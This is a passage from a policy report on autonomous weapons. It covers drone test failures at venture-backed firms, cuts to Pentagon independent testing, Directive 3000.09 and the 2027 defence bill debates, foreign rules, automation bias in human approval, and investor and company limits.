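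The four misses suggest that Virtus was performing badly, because a drone that hits its target half the time would miss four in a row in only about one in 16 such trials. But four attempts are too few to show how badly. Stark replied that it had crashed "a hundred times", because that is how it tests and develops (The Spectator Australia). Stark's rival Helsing hit five targets in the British trial and 17 in the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*.

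Germany nevertheless gave Stark a contract worth €269 million at first and up to €2.86 billion in all, The Jerusalem Post reported. Committing less than a tenth of the maximum at first is a sensible way to buy an unproven drone from a second supplier if the rest depends on Virtus doing better in further trials. Otherwise, the earlier trials had little effect on the decision.

Helsing's own drone, the HX-2, did much worse at the front than in those trials. Bloomberg obtained an internal German military presentation of 20 November 2025 about tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Several HX-2s had failed to take off, and some lacked promised artificial intelligence features (UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*). The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* lists guidance for the last stretch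 of the flight and target-recognition software among the missing features. A drone needs both when jamming cuts its radio link.

The German newspaper Welt put the HX-2's accuracy in Ukraine at 35%. Helsing disputed the reports and called the German document unverified. It said that the Ukrainian unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after the tests, and that the HX-2 had hit its targets close to 100% of the time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya (Militarnyi's *WELT*). Both accuracy figures could be right, because drones on a test range don't face Russian countermeasures. Helsing also said it was confident that the HX-2 would be highly accurate on the battlefield, including under jamming (United24 Media), which implies that it had not yet shown this. A hit rate of 35% would still be well above the 10% to 15% that Anduril gives for many drones earlier in the war, so the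 HX-2 may be worth buying even if Welt is right.

### The evidence of success

Successful tests get less press attention unless a company or an air force announces them. In July 2026 Anduril's drone wingman, the YFQ-44A, found and targeted a threat by itself and launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile under human supervision, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). The target was digital, so the test could not show whether the missile would have destroyed a real aircraft. It was also a single shot, probably in conditions the testers had chosen carefully.

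Users have also supplied some evidence. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it received through a £30 million contract. Luckey has said that Altius drones destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets, but Ukraine's armed forces treat weapons performance as secret and would not comment. The Saronic boat that helped rescue an American helicopter crew worked, but the rescue did not test it as a weapon.

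Outsiders have learned surprisingly little from combat use in 2026 about how well these weapons work. In April the Pentagon asked for much more money for drones and air defences of the kinds it had used in the war with Iran (Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026)). Military officials presumably know how those weapons performed, and they want more of them. But the request did not include hit rates or failure rates, and it covers products from many companies, old and new.

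None of these accounts shows whether an autonomous weapon can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. The reported failures are crashes, misses, stalled boats and insecure software. Either mistaken attacks have been rare, or few weapons have yet been autonomous enough to make them, or nobody has reported them.

### The cuts to independent testing

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees the Pentagon's weapons testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons issued to troops without adequate testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services still run most of the tests, but the office reviews their plans, checks that the data support the conclusions, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

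On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best weapons quickly. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and he expected it to save more than $300 million a year.

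GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports how many authorised civilian posts the office had left. The table gives these figures, with three of the office's specialist teams shown separately.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor held it. They said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in a bigger office, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity had fallen.

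Former officials disagree about how much the Pentagon has lost by cutting its testing office. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued its work but called it burdensome, and thought some scaling back might make sense because its role had grown. Both views appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Kendall's point is a fair argument for a smaller office, but perhaps not for one with only four people working on land warfare.

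The effect on venture-backed companies is largely indirect. The law requires the office to oversee major programmes above certain cost thresholds, and many cheap drones fall below them. The office can largely decide for itself whether to oversee programmes in the fast middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it was watching only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO has suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring the office to oversee such programmes. Without that requirement, a short-staffed office will probably give up its optional oversight first, and that includes oversight of much of the start-ups' work.

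The 2027 budget request would shrink the office again. Its funding would fall to $112.4 million, from $336.1 million in 2026 and $348.7 million in 2025, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The department wants its total budget for research, development and testing to grow from $210 billion in 2026 to $344 billion in 2027, so the office's share would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents per $1,000. The budget tables give no reason for the cut, but it would deliver most of the saving that Hegseth announced in 2025 and that Congress did not write into the 2026 budget. Congress has not approved the 2027 request, and the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office new duties for testing autonomous weapons.

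The public has also lost a rare source of independent test results for major weapons. The office published its latest annual report in March 2026, but the members of Congress wrote that by the end of July all its unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

### Do investors' deadlines weaken testing?

Venture funding could lead a start-up to use a weapon before it is properly tested, because the company may run out of cash if it waits. Suppose a start-up spends $25 million a year on staff and has nine months of money left. It needs a successful demonstration to raise its next round, and a month before the event its engineers find a fault that would take six months to fix properly. Waiting for the fix would cost $12.5 million in pay alone and might put the company out of business, so its managers would have a strong reason to patch the fault and go ahead. A large contractor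 would be under less pressure, because one late drone is unlikely to bankrupt it.

No public record documents such a decision. The reports show that venture-backed companies had failures while growing fast, and critics infer that the two are connected. The pressure may well have contributed in some cases. Investors also did not seem to mind the failures much. Anduril's valuation doubled to $61 billion within about six months of the reports on its crashes and boats, and investors valued Helsing at $18 billion after the reports on the HX-2. They may have thought, reasonably, that early failures reveal little about a company's future. But if bad test results do not lower a company's valuation, investors are giving managers little reason to avoid them.

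Venture money can also pay for more testing than a small prototype contract would. Anduril says it has more than 200 test engineers at six sites, who carry out thousands of tests a year.

The war in Ukraine explains some of the failures at least as well as investor pressure does. Anduril sent Ghost to a country under invasion, whose soldiers needed drones immediately, and waiting for perfect tests would also have led to deaths. Government policy explains other failures. The boat accidents happened in a programme the Pentagon started in 2023 to acquire thousands of drones quickly, and the Army was pleased to have a working command network within eight weeks. Investors cannot cut the Pentagon's test office, and officials decide whether to order a weapon that fails a trial.

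Companies without venture backing have had similar accidents. A General Atomics drone wingman crashed in April 2026 and was a total loss because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026)). According to Breaking Defense, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said afterwards, "This is exactly why we test". A Valkyrie drone made by Kratos, a listed contractor, crashed at a proving ground in Utah, according to TWZ. These cases can't show whether start-ups' drones crash more often, because nobody has published comparable numbers of flights.

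Start-ups defend testing in the same way as Meink. Anduril has said that "we do fail … a lot", and it compares its crashes to the early explosions of SpaceX's Starship rocket. The argument is good for developmental tests, where a company that never fails is probably testing too gently, but it gets weaker as a weapon nears its users. By the time a company demonstrates a drone to armies that may buy it, as Stark did, the drone should have a fair chance of hitting its target. Once soldiers depend on a weapon, as they did on Ghost, they bear the consequences of its failures. The argument also assumes that engineers correct each fault and repeat the relevant tests, and so far the public mostly has only the companies' word for that.

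Failure rates would help answer this question if they came with the number of trials and the stage of development. The incident repository in the Senate's draft bill could supply some of this data, but it would record failures and near misses without counting uneventful flights, so nobody could calculate rates from it alone. Researchers would then need to compare companies working on the same task. The Air Force could do this now with Anduril and General Atomics, which built drone wingmen to the same schedule under different kinds of ownership, though two companies are too few to prove much.

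The timing of shortened and skipped tests would be more revealing. If investors' deadlines weaken testing, a company would probably shorten or skip more tests in the months before a funding round than at other times, and its customers would later find more faults in the weapons it tested then. If shortened and skipped tests increased before contract deadlines but not before funding rounds, that would suggest the pressure comes from the government. The Pentagon could require suppliers to keep dated records of postponed and cancelled tests and of every software change, and let GAO compare them with the dates of funding rounds.

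## What do national rules require by way of human control?

The United States has some of the most detailed published rules on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each strike. Congress spent much of 2026 deciding whether to write that standard into law and make it more precise. Most other governments publish little more than a broad principle.

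### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) binds the department, not its suppliers. It covers the armed services and other parts of the department when they design, buy, test or use autonomous weapons. A company spending its investors' money can therefore build such a weapon without approval under the directive until the Pentagon gets involved.

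Human judgment here is a looser standard than steering the weapon or approving its strikes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains it as human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". A commander could meet that standard by studying a valley, concluding that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks, and sending a drone to hunt them for half an hour.

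The directive also does not ban any class of weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2012 version, and it does not appear in the 2023 version either.

The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons in two stages. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development, which usually begins once engineers have a reviewed preliminary design. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary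 for research. The three officials check that realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures, have confirmed that the design works, and that troops are trained to use the weapon.

Fielding includes giving troops a prototype for operational use, but not for exercises or experiments. The directive requires both the development and fielding reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. If a company has developed the weapon on its own, only the fielding review seems to apply, and by then investors have paid for its development.

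Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

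A gun mount like Bullfrog could therefore shoot down drones over a base on its own, without senior review, as long as a marine could stop it. This exemption probably covers much of the fast-growing counter-drone market. Any autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs the review. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and officials are supposed to record in writing why the exemption applies.

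In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The human-judgment standard and the law of war still apply, but the senior officials no longer check for compliance. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require a further notice when a waiver exceeds its expected duration, since a waiver can currently last for years.

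### One drone under the rule

Suppose an army buys a small armed drone and its maker keeps improving the software. The table follows the same drone through four versions.

| What the operator does | What the software does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers it into a truck by video | Keeps it stable | Probably outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand | No |
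| Marks a truck before jamming cuts the link | Flies the last stretch and hits that truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Marks a convoy of five trucks | Chooses which of the five to hit | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Draws a box on a map | Searches the box and attacks any truck of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |

Under the directive, a drone becomes an autonomous weapon when its software searches for a type of truck instead of trucks the operator has picked. Losing the radio link does not change its category, and neither does letting the software choose among the trucks in a convoy the operator has picked. The autonomous version may have the same frame, camera and warhead as the others, so a software update alone can change the drone's legal category. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous even if commanders never switch the new mode on.

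If the drone loses the marked truck behind some trees and hits a bus, it is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. The directive would call this an unintended engagement, which good testing should have made unlikely.

Jamming makes the hunting drone harder to approve. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more input from the operator. A drone with no radio link can't request input, so its software must be able to end the attack on its own, for example by diving the drone into an empty field after ten minutes. Nobody can supervise the drone either, so it can't qualify for the exemptions for supervised weapons.

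Few people would notice the update that made the drone autonomous. The maker's engineers would know, and an operator would see a new menu option. The military office that manages the drone would have to recognise that the change needs senior review. A Pentagon working group gives advice, but only when asked. The operational testing office, which has shrunk, shares responsibility for spotting changes that require new tests. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must report yearly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If officials misclassified the update as semi-autonomous, it would not appear in those reports or in a waiver notice.

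Buyers want the extra autonomy because each step allows attacks that jamming would have stopped. As an invented example, suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming cuts the link to 60 of them, and half of those that finish the flight hit something. With hand steering, 40 finish and 20 hit. If operators marked targets for 40 of the other 60 before losing contact, last-stretch guidance raises the total to 40 hits. Letting the remaining 20 drones search for their own targets raises it to 50. Most of the gain may therefore come from a version that needs no senior review, though a hard-pressed commander would still want the rest.

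The maker has financial reasons to sell the hunting version. Software that can follow a marked truck must already tell it apart from everything around it, so much of the development work is done. Selling a $1,000 update to the owners of 10,000 drones brings in $10 million without building any more drones, and investors value that kind of revenue at a software company's multiple. The senior review discourages the sale by delaying it. A company could finish the hunting software, sell the version that needs an operator to mark the target, and keep the rest ready until a customer asks for it.

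### The dispute over the definitions

Critics have complained about the word "appropriate" since 2012. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify the standard, and the Arms Control Association noted that officials had again left it undefined. A Pentagon official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech.

Some vagueness is reasonable, because a ship's missile defence and a drone searching for targets over a town need very different amounts of human attention. But that does not explain why the Pentagon has not set a minimum for each kind of use. It could, for instance, publish the largest area and longest time a drone may search for targets without contact with its operator.

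Tan sees the disagreement over what "autonomous weapon" means as a gap that the Pentagon's push for artificial intelligence has exposed, and argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. The drone example supports him, because the existing test easily classifies the last three versions. The test is harder to apply to software further from the weapon. If a program lists 50 targets and an officer clicks through them, the officer has formally selected each one. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon suggest and rank targets for an operator, and it does not cover systems that are not weapons. An update could bring such programs under the rules without changing the definition that works for drones.

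Overhauling the definition would also affect other texts that rely on the current wording. One is S. 4656, a Senate bill published by govinfo, which repeats the wording almost exactly and also covers contracts to supply the Pentagon with AI models. If the Pentagon redefined the term, its reports to Congress before and after the change would count different weapons. A narrower definition could also remove weapons from senior review without any change to the weapons.

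### The June 2026 order

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Besides the rewrite of the directive, the memorandum requires an annual review and asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It also gave the Pentagon 120 days to find ways to adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers faster.

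The deadline for rewriting the directive passed on 3 September, apparently without a new text, so the 2023 version still applies. The order does not tell officials to drop the human-judgment standard, and its effect will depend on what they treat as an unnecessary barrier. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 suggests they will interpret this broadly, since it held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". However, a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

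### What Congress proposed, and what became of it

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives but not a law, which is the main reason the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year matters. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put detailed rules into its draft. Liang reports that most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

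The draft would write the directive's standard and review process into law, and would require that people hold "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would set criteria for testing, create a repository for failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

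Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The two aims can be compatible, since commanders may be more willing to use weapons they can stop. But the draft would mainly regulate how the Pentagon adopts autonomous weapons and would not slow their adoption.

The Senate text keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never required a person to approve each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore slightly overstate its effect when they write that it would block the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. The supervision rule could be more restrictive. A strict reading would rule out the hunting drone that flies on after jamming, because nobody could watch it or call it off, but a loose reading would allow the drone if a timer ended its attack.

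The House instead told the Pentagon to write the rules. The table compares the Senate committee's draft with the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* and later changes that Basumallik and colleagues describe.

| | Senate committee | House |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Congress, in the law itself | The Pentagon, within a year |
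| Stopping a weapon | Supervision, intervention and a manual fallback | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for override |
| Responsibility | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible |
| Records | Target-selection data and logic | "Appropriate" requirements for traceability |
| Software changes | The directive's review process, as law | Procedures for fielding changed software rapidly |
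| Software that recommends targets | Rules for military AI as well as weapons | Explicitly within the new policy |
| Incidents | Repository of failures and near misses | Reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate and House versions differ on what would happen after a software update to the drone in the example. The Senate would make the senior review a legal duty, while the House would ask the Pentagon for a quick way to field a weapon after its software changes. The House version also has strengths. It names software used to develop and recommend targets, which the directive leaves out, and it would require reports to Congress twice a year until 2032 on which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. The Senate text does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review.

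Other bills went further on single points. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, for example, would also have banned using AI to target nuclear weapons. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the final defence bill.

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency about the war with Iran. The full Senate never voted on the draft. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a vote to open debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and negotiators worked from the two texts.

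On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill. The opening parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on buying and research, include sections on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed boats and on access to the operational testing office's annual reports. They also include a "test and evaluation repository", which appears to be the House's directory of test sites, not the Senate's record of failures. No section heading in those parts mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09. That is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the human-control rules, because the House had placed its version in a later part of its bill, on cyberspace, and the headings don't show which chamber's approach won. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, so the directive remained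 the working rule.

### What other countries require

Britain's standard is close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The amount of involvement required depends on the situation, so the hunting drone might meet the standard over an empty battlefield but not over a town.

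Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. This is less strict than it sounds, because a commander who sets the area where a weapon may attack keeps some control. The agreement was also a promise by a government that has since left office. The parliamentary budget committee, which votes on contracts above €25 million, may be a stronger check, but a software update for drones the army already owns could easily fall below that threshold.

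Ukraine's practice depends more on conditions at the front than on published doctrine. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Units that choose their own drones can adopt a new operating mode quickly, so much of the judgment about using it falls to their commanders.

Israel keeps most of its rules in internal military orders. Its army says analysts must independently check the targets that software suggests. If followed, this requirement is firmer than the American standard.

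China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks describes them as weapons that combine five features: they kill, they act without any human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them, they attack indiscriminately, and they learn beyond what people expected. The hunting drone would fall outside this definition if it had a working off switch.

### Does a person's approval amount to control?

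The strongest reports that human approval can become a formality come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers using Lavender, a program that marked suspected militants, often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Its sources said the army knew that the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the report is right, one officer could approve about 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes unless the check caught some.

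More time to review a target would not help a person who has only the information the machine used. A missile strike on a school in Iran in 2026 killed 175 people, mostly girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whose argument O'Shaughnessy and Oyer recount, blames outdated information in the Maven targeting system. The building had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. Baker wrote that others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If his account is right, an officer checking the target against the same records would have approved it. Approval adds control when the person has another source of information, such as a recent photograph, and time to use it.

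Experiments show that people rely on machines even when they have better information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those with no aid. People with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on the task.

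Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military use in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The result suggests that a short course on AI could lead operators to rely on it too much, though a survey experiment can't reproduce the fear and fatigue of a real attack.

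Crews have made deadly mistakes in combat both by trusting automated systems and by disregarding their data. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was a fighter diving at them and shot it down, killing 290 people. People who want more autonomy can fairly cite the Vincennes case.

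Approval has other benefits that accuracy scores don't measure. It limits how many attacks a small force can make, since each one takes somebody's time, and it makes an identifiable person responsible for each decision. This can be unfair. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and an operator with 20 seconds per target fits the description. Limits a commander sets beforehand on area, time and type of target may protect civilians better than a hurried approval. They work best where few civilians are present, but they give nobody a chance to notice that the situation has changed since launch.

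Armed forces could measure how well a given approval step catches mistakes. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. An operator who approves everything allows 10 mistaken strikes. One who rejects eight of the wrong targets and nine of the 90 right ones allows two mistaken strikes and still approves 81 proper targets. In training, testers could add known false targets to the queue and count how many each operator rejects at different speeds. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. If operators reject hardly any of the false targets at the pace a unit expects in combat, their approval is a formality, and the unit needs to slow down or give them better information.

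## Can investors and companies set limits of their own?

Until the Pentagon gets involved, a weapons company's managers and investors are the main people who can limit what it builds. A few have set real limits. But a limit usually costs money, and a competitor that accepts no limit can often take the deal or the contract instead.

### What an investor can do

A venture firm can promise its backers, in the fund's founding agreement, that it won't invest in certain industries, such as tobacco or weapons. A backer can also negotiate the right to sit out a particular deal, but this changes little for the company receiving the investment. If a pension fund that supplied 5% of the venture fund's money opts out of a $50 million investment in a drone maker, the other backers cover the missing $2.5 million.

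Before investing, the firm does due diligence by checking the company's finances, contracts and technology. It can ask what the drone does when it loses its radio link, or whether a software setting would let the drone choose its own targets. Some answers may be military secrets. The company also decides how much time and information to give, and one that is popular with investors can give very little, as SpaceX did in its private rounds.

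A firm that leads an early round often gets a seat on the board, where it can question managers about testing and vote to replace the chief executive. But American directors have to serve the company and its shareholders. A director can easily argue that a reckless product would damage the company, but has weaker grounds for asking the company to give up a lawful and profitable one. Later investors usually have less say because the same money buys a smaller share at a higher valuation. At Anduril's $61 billion valuation, $100 million bought about 0.16% of the company.

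Investors can also write limits into the terms of their shares. Venture investors commonly get a veto over a sale of the company, or over new shares that would rank above theirs. They could ask for a similar veto over selling any weapon that picks human targets by itself. Private companies rarely publish their share terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any weapons maker has accepted such a veto.

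Investors who cannot persuade a company to set limits can try to sell their shares, although private companies often restrict sales. A sale takes no cash out of the company because the shares pass to another owner, so it hurts the company only if enough investors leave to make the next funding round harder to raise.

These powers weaken when investors compete to get in. Suppose a company wants $1 billion and investors offer $3 billion. The company can turn away every investor who sets a condition, as long as the others offer at least $1 billion. A condition may also lower the company's valuation. The drone maker in the earlier example would be worth $10 billion if it won a programme of record and $500 million if it didn't. A limit that cut its chance of winning one from 30% to 20% would take $950 million off its valuation, and the other shareholders would probably object.

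Investors have the most influence in small early rounds, when one firm may supply most of the money. They would also gain some influence if funding became scarce. Many would not use it to limit the autonomy of weapons, because they think better weapons protect democracies and expect hostile governments to ignore any limit.

### What funds exclude in writing

Venture firms seldom publish their exclusions. Public investors usually do, and European ones have narrowed theirs since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

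The European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, used to finance projects with both civilian and military uses only if it expected most of the revenue to come from civilian customers. It dropped that test in 2024 and later accepted purely military projects. Euronews (2026) reported that the bank's security and defence financing roughly quadrupled in 2025, to about €4 billion. This was 5% of its financing in the EU, a share it had planned to reach in 2026. Weapons and ammunition remain excluded, according to European Newsroom's *EU development bank on track to expand defence financing*.

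The European Investment Bank's *EIB Group excluded activities* (2026) allows companies that receive its financing to make weapons, "provided that EIB Group financing does not support these activities". A company could therefore borrow €20 million from the bank for reconnaissance drones and spend the €20 million of its own money that this frees up on armed ones.

The rule for venture funds is looser still. Since April 2026, the European Investment Fund (2026), which belongs to the same group, has required defence funds it backs to put at least two-thirds of their invested capital into businesses with no weapons or ammunition activity. If it put €50 million into a €300 million fund, that fund could still invest up to €100 million in weapons makers, twice the public contribution. Counter Balance (2026), which campaigns against this kind of lending, calls weapons and ammunition manufacturing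 the only red line left. It reports that the European Investment Fund's defence investments grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2025, to €376 million.

Neither rule depends on how much control a person keeps over the weapon. The EIB could help lend to Quantum Systems for its reconnaissance drones, but it would not finance a factory making ordinary artillery shells, which have no autonomy.

EU rules on sustainable finance have a similar gap. They require many funds to disclose any investment in makers of anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, or chemical or biological weapons, but autonomous weapons are not on that list. The rules never banned sustainable funds from buying arms companies' shares, so Shaping Tomorrow's *Re-Rated* (2026) exaggerates the legal change when it describes defence as having switched from excluded to eligible. Many fund managers had excluded the whole industry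 by choice, and EU officials have since made clear that they need not.

Large public funds are also reconsidering their limits on arms investments. Kenfo, which pays for storing Germany's nuclear waste, has dropped its rule against investing in companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from defence, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it would exclude Anduril and might admit a carmaker that built the same drone in a small defence division. Norway's sovereign wealth fund instead excludes companies by type of weapon. Its 2021 guidelines list nuclear weapons, mines and cluster munitions, among others, but not autonomous weapons. A committee was due to report in October 2026 on whether to loosen the exclusions.

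### The cluster munitions precedent

Some countries have gone further and made it illegal to finance cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Bombs that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons and forbids member states to help anyone make them. Many campaigners and some governments interpret the ban on assistance as covering finance.

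Belgium passed the first law in 2007, before the treaty existed. Countries including Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and Italy followed. Ireland's law covers public money, while New Zealand's makes it a crime for anyone to invest money knowing it will be used to make the weapons. The Dutch rule bans investment in the producers themselves, but exempts index funds if the producers make up less than 5% of the index.

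The Dutch peace organisation PAX counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in cluster munition producers in 2017, and 88 with $9 billion in 2018. Much of the fall came from two American companies leaving the list of producers. One of them, Textron, had announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons. It said Washington's approval for foreign sales had become hard to get, so the loss of customers probably mattered at least as much as pressure from investors. The South Korean group Hanwha, which also sells solar panels in Europe, moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020, which solved a problem for its shareholders but did not end production.

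The laws have had no visible effect on the main military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Russia has used the weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States began sending its own to Ukraine in 2023.

No comparable law covers autonomous weapons, partly because no treaty bans them. Belgium showed that a country can act before a treaty exists, but a law on autonomous weapons would be much harder to apply. A bank can identify the makers of cluster munitions because these are recognisable objects that the treaty defines. With autonomous weapons, a software update could make a lawful investment unlawful. A law that used the ICRC's broad definition would also cover missile defences that many governments already own. Most of the governments that passed cluster munition laws are now trying to buy more drones, so they have little reason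 to deter investors in the companies that make them.

A narrower law might work better. It could ban financing only for weapons sold with a mode for attacking people whom no operator has selected, and require makers to certify that they don't offer such a mode. Investors would then have something definite to check, but they would still depend on the maker's honesty about its software.

### What the companies promise

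When Helsing announced its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it promised that a human operator would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. That promise allows the drone to pick its own targets with a person only on the loop. Helsing also advertised that the drone could search for targets and attack them without a data connection. If the link drops before anyone has selected a target, nobody is in or on the loop when the drone picks one.

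Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. His prediction may prove right, but Directive 3000.09 has never banned such weapons. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, has spoken of keeping an accountable person in the loop for decisions that could kill. His co-founder Palmer Luckey has questioned whether refusing autonomy is the more moral choice, pointing out that a land mine can't tell a school bus from a tank. These two views are compatible if a commander can be accountable for a weapon without choosing each target.

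Very little binds companies to the limits they set for themselves. A product announcement is not a contract with the public. A company that lied to its investors about a product could face a fraud claim, but one that changed its mind generally would not. In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge from its published principles. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A government could write a company's promise into a purchase contract, but it could later waive the clause or order the autonomous version instead.

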